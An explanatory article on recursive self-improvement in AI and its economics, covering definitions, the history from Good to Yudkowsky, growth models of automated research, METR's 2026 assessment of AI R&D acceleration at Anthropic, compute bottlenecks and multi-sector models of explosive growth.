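# Recursive self-improvement and abrupt economic change: effects on labour markets and physical infrastructure

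## What recursive self-improvement is, and what an abrupt economic change would be

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help with the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model that writes faster training code or finds a better learning algorithm helps to build the next model, which can then do the same work better. For most of the idea's history, its proponents asked how intelligent machines might become, and how soon. Economists later asked whether total output would grow faster, what would happen to jobs and wages, and how quickly power stations and factories could keep up. Some expect growth of a few per cent a year, while others have built economic models in which output approaches infinity within years.

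### What people mean by the term

In a 2026 research note, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, set out the competing definitions of recursive self-improvement. All of them involve feedback from what AI models can do to how quickly the models improve. For some people, among them the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback is enough. The researcher Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential. The AI company Anthropic, in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says that no one has yet built one.

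Whether recursive self-improvement has already happened depends on how it is defined. The loosest definition, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, could describe almost anything since the dawn of humanity, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the Anthropic essay, elsewhere distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects both, along with some sixty years of rival terms. In computer science, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" cover very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers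 to one that conducts AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work. They ask whether AI shows self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute (the chip capacity used to train models). Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. A laboratory could give every research job to AI and still slow down if each discovery made the next one harder, or keep its human staff and accelerate if the AI's contribution grew quickly enough. On their rough calibration, the feedback from AI into AI research is too weak today for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is getting stronger. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity at a finite date, while most writers use it for any very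 rapid rise in capabilities caused by AI improving AI.

### From Good's machine to growth economics

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that a capable enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that people would no longer need to work. He made the idea famous in a 1965 paper, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes at length in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He thought it more probable than not that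 someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

The last step of Good's argument is weak, because a machine that can design a better machine may only be able to design a slightly better one. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, an endless series of generations would together gain only twice what the first did, and all of Good's premises would still be true. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

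Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, argued that a process able to improve other processes, once turned on itself, should either flatline or "FOOM" (improve explosively), and would almost never proceed at a human pace. Yudkowsky (2013) framed the question in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much an AI's thinking power grows when it uses that power to improve itself. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of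 a second. The delay before a gain can be used to make further gains therefore matters as much as the size of the gain. This delay is shorter for an AI that rewrites its own software than for one that must wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky described several points on this scale. In a "fizzle", returns fall so steeply that millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. In a "combustion", AI joins an economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth rises gradually, perhaps until world output doubles every year or every month. In an "explosion", one system improves itself far faster than the economy can respond.

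Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought the question into growth theory with *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In it, they took the standard equation for how researchers turn existing knowledge into new ideas and let machines take over some of the researchers' work. The subject has since become more central to economics. At a Stanford conference in September 2025, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek told economists to assume that AI matching the best human minds in nearly every field already existed, and to work out the consequences (described in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*).

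### The vocabulary of growth

Economic models of automation start from the task, a unit of work that either a person or a machine can do. Aghion and colleagues give examples from their own research, such as typing papers, ordering supplies, analysing data and solving mathematical problems. Output is Y = F(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ), where each X is the amount of one task done. Automating a task means having machines supply its X.

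Most of the other terms fit into one equation, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use for a simple economy:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L is labour and K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. A is total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If A doubles, the same people with the same machines produce twice as much. The exponents are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in output caused by a 1% change in labour or capital, with everything else fixed. Here, 1% more labour yields 0.7% more output. If competition sets wages, the exponent on labour also equals the labour share, which is the part of national income paid to people for work (wL/Y, where w is the wage). Economic models usually put the labour share between 60% and 70%.

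Research raises A, and research gets harder. Economists call this diminishing returns to research, or say that "ideas get harder to find". In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, Cunningham and colleagues note, steady progress has taken an ever-increasing quantity of research. To see what this does to growth, let S be the level of technology and hold research effort constant:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

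The left side is the amount of new technology per unit of time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β), so the sign of β determines whether growth slows, stays constant or speeds up as S rises.

If β is above zero, the growth rate falls as technology advances, which is sub-exponential growth. At β = 0.5, each doubling of S takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If β is zero, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If β is below zero, the growth rate rises as technology advances, which is hyperbolic growth. At β = −0.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Because the doubling times keep shrinking in the same proportion, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time (two units of time if S starts at 1). The date at which the equation reaches infinity is the singularity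 date. No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation must fail before that date, but it can still describe the years leading up to it.

Aghion and colleagues showed how automation could move an economy from the slow case to the fast one. With β = 0.5 and a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows. If machines do all the research, new ideas raise output, some of that output pays for more machines, and those machines find more ideas. The model then reaches a singularity with the same β. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type II" growth explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, growth rates climb without limit but stay finite on every date. They also gave some of the best reasons for doubt. One is that the easy ideas may run out. AI may be better than people at finding ideas, they write, but it would not change which ideas there are to find.

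### What would count as abrupt

Output growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. The growth rates often cited in this debate are further apart than they sound.

| Growth per year | Output doubles in | Output after ten years | Time to match a century of 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 100 years |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times | 14 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | 7.5 years |
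| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | 2.9 years |

"Abrupt" can mean a jump in the level of output. Suppose a one-time advance lets AI permanently take over some research tasks, while people remain essential for the rest. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, when ideas get harder to find, the economy becomes richer than it otherwise would, but its long-run growth rate does not change. The effect on annual growth in the meantime depends on how quickly the jump happens. A one-off doubling of output over thirty years adds a little over two percentage points to annual growth, while the same doubling over two and a half years pushes growth above 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu give this as one of their three arguments for very fast growth, since it holds even where bottlenecks rule out a lasting acceleration.

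An abrupt economic change can also mean a break in the growth rate. Cunningham's collection shows how widely the proposed thresholds vary. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and growth, defined "explosive growth" in 2021 as more than 30% a year for the world economy. The economist William Nordhaus put the "Singularity" at 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu require world output to exceed 130% of its highest earlier level, which excludes rebounds after a disaster. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) sets no percentage and defines growth as explosive when feedback overcomes diminishing returns and the rate keeps rising. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on the shape of growth, in which a takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling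 in four years means growing about 19% a year, so Christiano's slow takeoff nearly reaches Nordhaus's threshold.

"Abrupt" can also mean faster than workers and institutions can adjust. This sense has no growth threshold and doesn't require a jump or a break in the statistics. If one large occupation lost most of its work in two years, the people in it would find that abrupt even in an economy growing at 3%. Yudkowsky had this sense in mind when he described the "combustion" case as one that leaves people some chance to react, and Anthropic's essay ranks its scenarios by how much time they leave for society to adapt. Society has the most time if AI progress stalls, but even then Anthropic expects major changes, because a firm of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.

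### The historical record

Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for about a century and a half. This steady growth is the main reason many economists doubt that AI will break the trend. Aghion and colleagues calculate that machine computation has become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, yet growth did not accelerate.

The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher David Roodman, both quoted by Cunningham, see growth accelerating over the longer span of world history. Hanson wrote in 2008 that the world economy, then doubling about every fifteen years, could come to double in a week to a month. In 2020, Roodman fitted an equation to the history of world output and found that its projection reaches infinity in finite time. He did not believe output would become infinite, but he thought another economic explosion was likely if past patterns continue,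 with AI its most plausible cause.

Economic growth may have accelerated in earlier periods and held steady more recently. Erdil and Besiroglu explain the earlier acceleration as a feedback loop in which better technology fed more people, who then found more ideas. In the twentieth century, population growth slowed in richer countries and world economic growth stopped rising. On this account, growth is steady at 2% because higher output no longer leads to a larger population, and AI workers would restore the loop because higher output could pay for more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the evidence for the distant past is thin, and some historians give more of the credit to culture and institutions. A curve fitted to ancient estimates is therefore weak evidence on its own. The case for a new acceleration depends on whether AI could have the effect on growth that population once had.

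For recursive self-improvement to cause an abrupt economic change, AI would first have to speed up AI research by more than the research gets harder, and the better systems would then have to raise output across the whole economy. Tasks that machines cannot do could limit total output. Firms and governments would also have to let AI do the work it can do. The change would affect people first through lost jobs, then through wages and the division of income between workers and owners of capital. It would also affect physical infrastructure, as chips, power and land became the scarce inputs, and the effects would be largest if automated factories could build more factories.

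## When AI research done by AI speeds itself up

AI companies already use their own models to write research code and run experiments. For progress to speed up from this help alone, each improvement has to lead to a larger one. Cunningham and colleagues expressed this condition in terms of three factors and tried to estimate each.

### How the loop works

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that needs half as much compute is twice as efficient. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

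Algorithmic efficiency and training compute together determine how capable the next model is. That model then adds to the laboratory's research effort, which combines human researchers, the AI agents working with them and the chips that run experiments. More research effort finds better algorithms, and the loop begins again. It speeds up by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1

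Each factor is an elasticity. The return to research, r, is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so it accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The other two measure how much more research a laboratory does when its AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when training gets more efficient.

If the product of the three is 0.5, each round gains half as much as the one before, as in the objection to Good's argument, and a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually adds up to 2%. If the product is above 1, each round gains more than the last, and the acceleration sustains itself.

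The factors can change over time, so a loop may pass the threshold for a while and then drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. For instance, a model's efficiency might depend on two processes that use the same amount of compute, only one of which AI can improve. Perfecting that one would only halve the total compute. Their calibration leaves out the revenue that better AI earns and that pays for more chips, because this feedback takes longer.

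### Putting numbers on the condition

When progress is steady, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, based on a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips have also grown roughly threefold a year. The two growth rates are therefore about equal, which gives a return of about 1.

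The analysis measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, each doubling of training compute went with about 4.5 more points, which is 6.5 in the units of the condition. The analysis assumes that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equivalent increase in chips.

That leaves the response of research effort to capabilities, ε, for which there is almost no direct evidence. The condition becomes

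1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε > 0.15

One extra point on the index must therefore add about 15% to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

To estimate how much AI helps, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. In spring 2026, Anthropic engineers said in a company survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point. The three factors then multiply to 0.56.

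Neither the 15% nor the 9% is firm. The 15% depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that differ widely. If research effort triples every year, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected imply the following:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 | 0.42 |
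| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| 3 times | Pretraining (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 3.5 times | The whole process of building a model | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 10 times | The whole process, 2026 estimate | 2.1 | 0.07 |

With the highest estimate, the reported 9% a point would already be enough. But research effort has probably also been growing faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort lowers the return to research and raises the threshold again.

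The 9% depends on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which is hard to judge. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a similar survey of model use, partly because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is only 4% a point. Engineering is also only part of research, so a laboratory whose engineers work four times as fast does not do four times as much research if it still has to wait for experiments to finish.

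Counts of code avoid the problem of self-report but have other problems. Anthropic said that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the code is as good as before, line for line, and no more verbose. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

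More recent self-reports are much higher. By October 2026, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A twelvefold gain over 16 points would be 15.5% a point, just over the threshold, but the internal models are presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would lower the average. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff answered them on Slack with little effort.

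An average over nearly two years also hides the trend. Cunningham and colleagues expect ε to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The newer figures fit that expectation and make it more likely that the loop is approaching the threshold, but they are too weak to show that it has reached it.

### If AI did all the research

The condition becomes simpler if AI can do everything a human researcher does. As Ord (2026) sets out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run is then its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. Doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce, so the two responses multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

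Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimate r for AI software at about 1.2 to 1.9. If so, fully automated research would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips, and more sharply at higher r. Suppose that twice the research effort finds improvements twice as fast. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 89% as long as the one before, and ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take 6.3 times as long as the first. At r = 1.9, each takes about 72% as long, and ten take 3.4 times as long as the first. Without acceleration, ten doublings would take ten times as long as the first.

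A threefold yearly gain means efficiency now doubles in under eight months. From that pace, the thousandfold gain would take about four years at r = 1.2 and a little over two years at r = 1.9. It would come sooner if replacing a few thousand human researchers with far more AI ones gave progress an initial push. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the period after full automation of AI research, treating r, the initial push and the remaining room for improvement as uncertain. They thought it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years would.

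These results are sensitive to small errors in r. At r = 0.8, each doubling would take about 19% longer than the last. Laboratories also made their past efficiency gains while their stock of chips was growing quickly, so some of the apparently high return to research may have come from the chips.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence on the pace of progress inside an AI laboratory. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR set out to determine whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether something would soon stop it.

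Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code volume and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of METR's account, including its statement that Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information it considered too sensitive.

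On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated from all its evidence that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. It estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers, though METR saw some signs that autonomous research by AI would soon matter more.

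Including Anthropic's unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Anthropic had published the lower figure with its Haiku 5.5 model. thezvi notes that, based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once with the Mythos models and otherwise kept its old pace.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and say whether its findings depended on the removed material. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing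 that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported a finding more awkward for Anthropic, that its public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR judged from the assessment that the company appeared to have already crossed it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A company can meet this threshold without meeting the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and vice versa.

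A loop well below the threshold can double the pace. Let P be the product of the three factors in the condition. If staff and chips grow at a constant rate and P stays constant below 1, capabilities eventually grow 1/(1 − P) times as fast as they would without AI's help. A P of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace, and the calibrated value of 0.56 multiplies it by 2.3, which is within METR's range. The faster pace lasts only as long as staff and chips keep growing. Compute only has to keep growing at its old rate in this model, so the faster pace is compatible with METR's finding that growth in training compute had not sped up.

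A one-off gain could also look like acceleration for a while. Suppose AI doubles research effort once and adds nothing further, while other inputs still triple the effort every year and r is 1. The pace of algorithmic progress doubles at first, then falls to 1.2 times its old level after one year and 1.06 times after two, because the laboratory has used up the easier ideas sooner.

The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that three of four measures of capability had accelerated around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and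 no outside tools, did not accelerate. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

Even so, the assessment should change expectations. In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Within about a year, a related measure had doubled at one company.

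### Limits on the loop

METR found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding. Other researchers have found several places where the loop in which AI speeds up AI research could weaken.

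AI laboratories test ideas by training models, which requires chips. In 2024, about 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its released models. If AI supplies unlimited researchers but the number of chips stays fixed, the gain in research effort depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If the two have equal weight in research and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that neither easily replaces the other, ten times as much AI labour raises research effort only 1.8 times, and unlimited labour only doubles it. With an elasticity of 2, ten times as much labour raises effort more than fourfold, and adding more labour can raise it without limit.

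In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in the relative price of researchers and chips, but their results were inconclusive. The answer depends heavily on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs or can stay small. As a cheap way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the chips, and with both.

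Chips can seriously limit AI research even if labour substitutes for them fairly well. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share also measures labour's weight in research, doubling the AI workforce raises research effort by only about a quarter. A fully automated laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would then accelerate only if r exceeded 3, which is well above Ho and Whitfill's range. However, more efficient algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Revenue from AI can also pay for more chips, although the feedback loop then depends on that spending.

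Training compute may also matter because new methods may pay off mainly in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025) that algorithms for pretraining had improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times a year at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capabilities equal the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing because there is not enough compute to use the better algorithms. Since capabilities no longer respond to algorithms, the product in the condition falls to zero.

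They also point out that laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected ever larger training runs. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. Gundlach's finding is therefore better evidence of what researchers have looked for than of what methods exist, and AI could be set to look for other kinds.

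AI agents might also run out of ideas. METR researchers tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding more, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. A leading laboratory has far more to improve than one small program, but the test suggests that spending more on agents does not yet replace researchers who can think of new directions. AI may be catching up there too. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making AI research decisions, the models it released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64% of the time.

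### How short the loop can get

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time because its equations let every gain feed back instantly. In practice, a laboratory must design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles fit before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, however large, so capabilities cannot reach infinity by that date.

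Models of self-improving AI can give very different results depending on whether improvement is continuous or arrives in steps. Suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of capabilities. If improvement is continuous, the model reaches a singularity, where capabilities become infinite at a finite date. If it arrives in steps of fixed duration, capabilities grow doubly exponentially, which is extremely fast, but they stay finite.

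A singularity requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985. If AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, reaching infinity after four years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit. How much each generation adds hardly matters by comparison, since adding one unit every time is enough if the generation times shrink quickly enough.

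Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, and developing a better way to pretrain models takes months. An AI can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes it capable, and the gains would soon run out. Ord therefore expects progress to speed up as AI shortens generation times, then settle into much faster exponential growth, and finally level off near some limit.

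This argument does not rule out very fast progress. A loop that ran at a constant ten times the speed of human researchers would still produce a decade of progress every year. Ord's result is also compatible with the condition proposed by Cunningham and colleagues, which tests whether progress is accelerating now, not whether it will reach infinity. But Ord's result does undermine attempts to predict the date of a singularity from recent data. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be accelerating, but continuing that pattern would never produce a singularity. Ord recommends that laboratories report their generation times, which could show how much faster the loop can still become.

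### Narrow and broad capabilities

Much of the modelling of automated research concerns efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more AI workers of the same ability. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, to distinguish it from one in which AI becomes more intelligent. Holding ability fixed is conservative in that AI could also work on making itself more able. But it may also be too generous, because adding workers would not supply a skill that they all lack. Recent AI progress has relied heavily on training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, and Ord doubts that even unlimited compute would produce strong performance on other tasks.

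Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into self-improvement. AI could therefore improve quickly at optimising AI but much more slowly at the work most firms pay for.

The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate has an extra term, which measures whether better algorithms are becoming more or less useful for broad tasks. Suppose the feedback in algorithms has a total strength of 1.2, where anything above 1 means acceleration, but each 1% gain in algorithms makes further gains 0.3% less useful for broad tasks. The total for broad capabilities is then 0.9, so progress in broad capabilities slows while AI research speeds up.

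Narrow capabilities would probably extend beyond AI research to other work that a computer can check, including software, games and much of mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine AI solving old mathematical puzzles and finding new materials through computational chemistry, but progressing slowly in messier fields. METR's doubled pace is consistent with this view, since it applies to well-specified tasks and AI's measured contribution to economic output is still small.

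The gap might not last. A narrow system searching for higher benchmark scores could discover algorithms that let AI learn from very few examples, or keep learning while it works. AI that could learn an unfamiliar job that way would no longer need someone to write an automatic check for the job first.

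## How faster AI progress could become explosive economic growth

Faster AI progress can speed up the whole economy only if AI also does work other than improving AI, or finds ideas that other industries can use, because better training code does not by itself produce more houses, medicines or meals. Growth economists study this by treating AI as a kind of labour that an economy can build.

### Labour that output can buy

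In the simple economy Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, doubling the stock of machines and buildings (K) while the workforce (L) stays the same raises output (Y) by only 23%. Some of the extra output can pay for more machines, but each further doubling also adds 23%, because the number of workers stays the same. Since higher output no longer brings more people, lasting growth depends on new ideas (a higher A), which people also have to find.

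Suppose now that AI does a share f of the work that people used to do, and let M be the amount of work AI does:

Y = A × M^(0.7f) × L^(0.7(1−f)) × K^0.3

An economy can buy M with its output, just as it buys K. If f is 0.5, doubling both M and K raises output by 57%. If f is 1, doubling both doubles output, which pays for the next doubling, so growth no longer slows even without new ideas. New ideas then raise the growth rate. Suppose each unit of capital, including AI, produces 0.4 units of output a year. An economy that reinvests a quarter of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year then grows by 5% a year. If better technology doubles what each unit produces, growth triples to 15%.

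In their 2023 review of the arguments, Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth largely on this change. They also stress how fast an AI workforce could grow. The human workforce grows by around 1% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If AI could do every kind of work and the AI workforce grew at that pace, output in the equation would grow by about 90% a year, even with no other new capital and no new ideas. AI that only did office work would add much less, because chips alone cannot lay bricks or deliver parcels. Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections, from regulation to bottlenecks in production, and thought most of them unlikely to decide the matter. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high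 confidence was not warranted.

### How much automation is enough

Explosive growth may require much less than full automation if AI also does research. Davidson and colleagues worked out how much less, using a model with four sectors. Software research makes AI algorithms more efficient, chip research makes each chip better, general research raises productivity in the rest of the economy, and the final output sector produces the goods and services that people consume or invest. In each sector, AI does a share of the tasks that people used to do: f_S in software, f_H in chips (hardware), f_A in general research and f_Y in final output.

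The size of the AI workforce is software efficiency multiplied by chip quality and by the number of chips. If that workforce grows by 1%, it feeds back on itself through each sector:

- Software research effort rises by f_S per cent. The return to research in software is 1 in this calibration, so software efficiency eventually rises by f_S per cent too.
- Chip research effort rises by f_H per cent. The return to research is about 5, so chip quality rises by 5f_H per cent.
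- General research effort rises by f_A per cent, but the return is only about 0.32. The gain in productivity then grows as the economy adds buildings and machines to match its higher output. With a labour share of 0.6, this multiplies the gain by 1/0.6, so output rises by 0.53f_A per cent.
- In final production, AI workers directly raise output by f_Y per cent once other capital has caught up.

The extra output in the last two cases pays for more chips. Adding the four effects gives the condition for growth to keep accelerating:

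f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A + f_Y > 1

As with AI research alone, each round of gains is smaller than the last if the total is below 1 and larger if it is above 1. Above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which is what Davidson and colleagues mean by "explosive".

The returns for chips and general research come from a 2020 study in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with the progress it produced. Each doubling of cumulative research effort on chips was associated with about five doublings of chip quality, compared with about a third of a doubling of productivity in the economy as a whole. This is why chip research has so much weight in the condition.

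The four coefficients add up to 7.53, so automating about 13% of the tasks in every sector (1/7.53) is enough to reach the threshold. Automating 20% of chip research alone would also be enough. Software research alone would need 100% automation, as would final production alone, which is the case described above of a fully automated economy with no new ideas. Automating general research alone would not be enough, even at 100%.

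Growth responds to automation slowly at first and then steeply. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, put the level of automation that doubles long-run growth at 8%, already most of the way to 13%. Above the threshold, their simulations give these dates:

| Share of tasks automated | Sum in the condition | Years to the singularity date |
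|---|---|---|
| 8% in every sector | 0.60 | none |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | about 9 |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | about 16 |
| 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | about 6 |

The date depends on where the feedback comes from as well as its total strength. Automating 20% of every sector gives stronger feedback than automating all of software research and 5% of everything else, but it takes three years longer. This is probably because software improves much faster than chips or general technology, so a feedback loop that runs mainly through software is faster.

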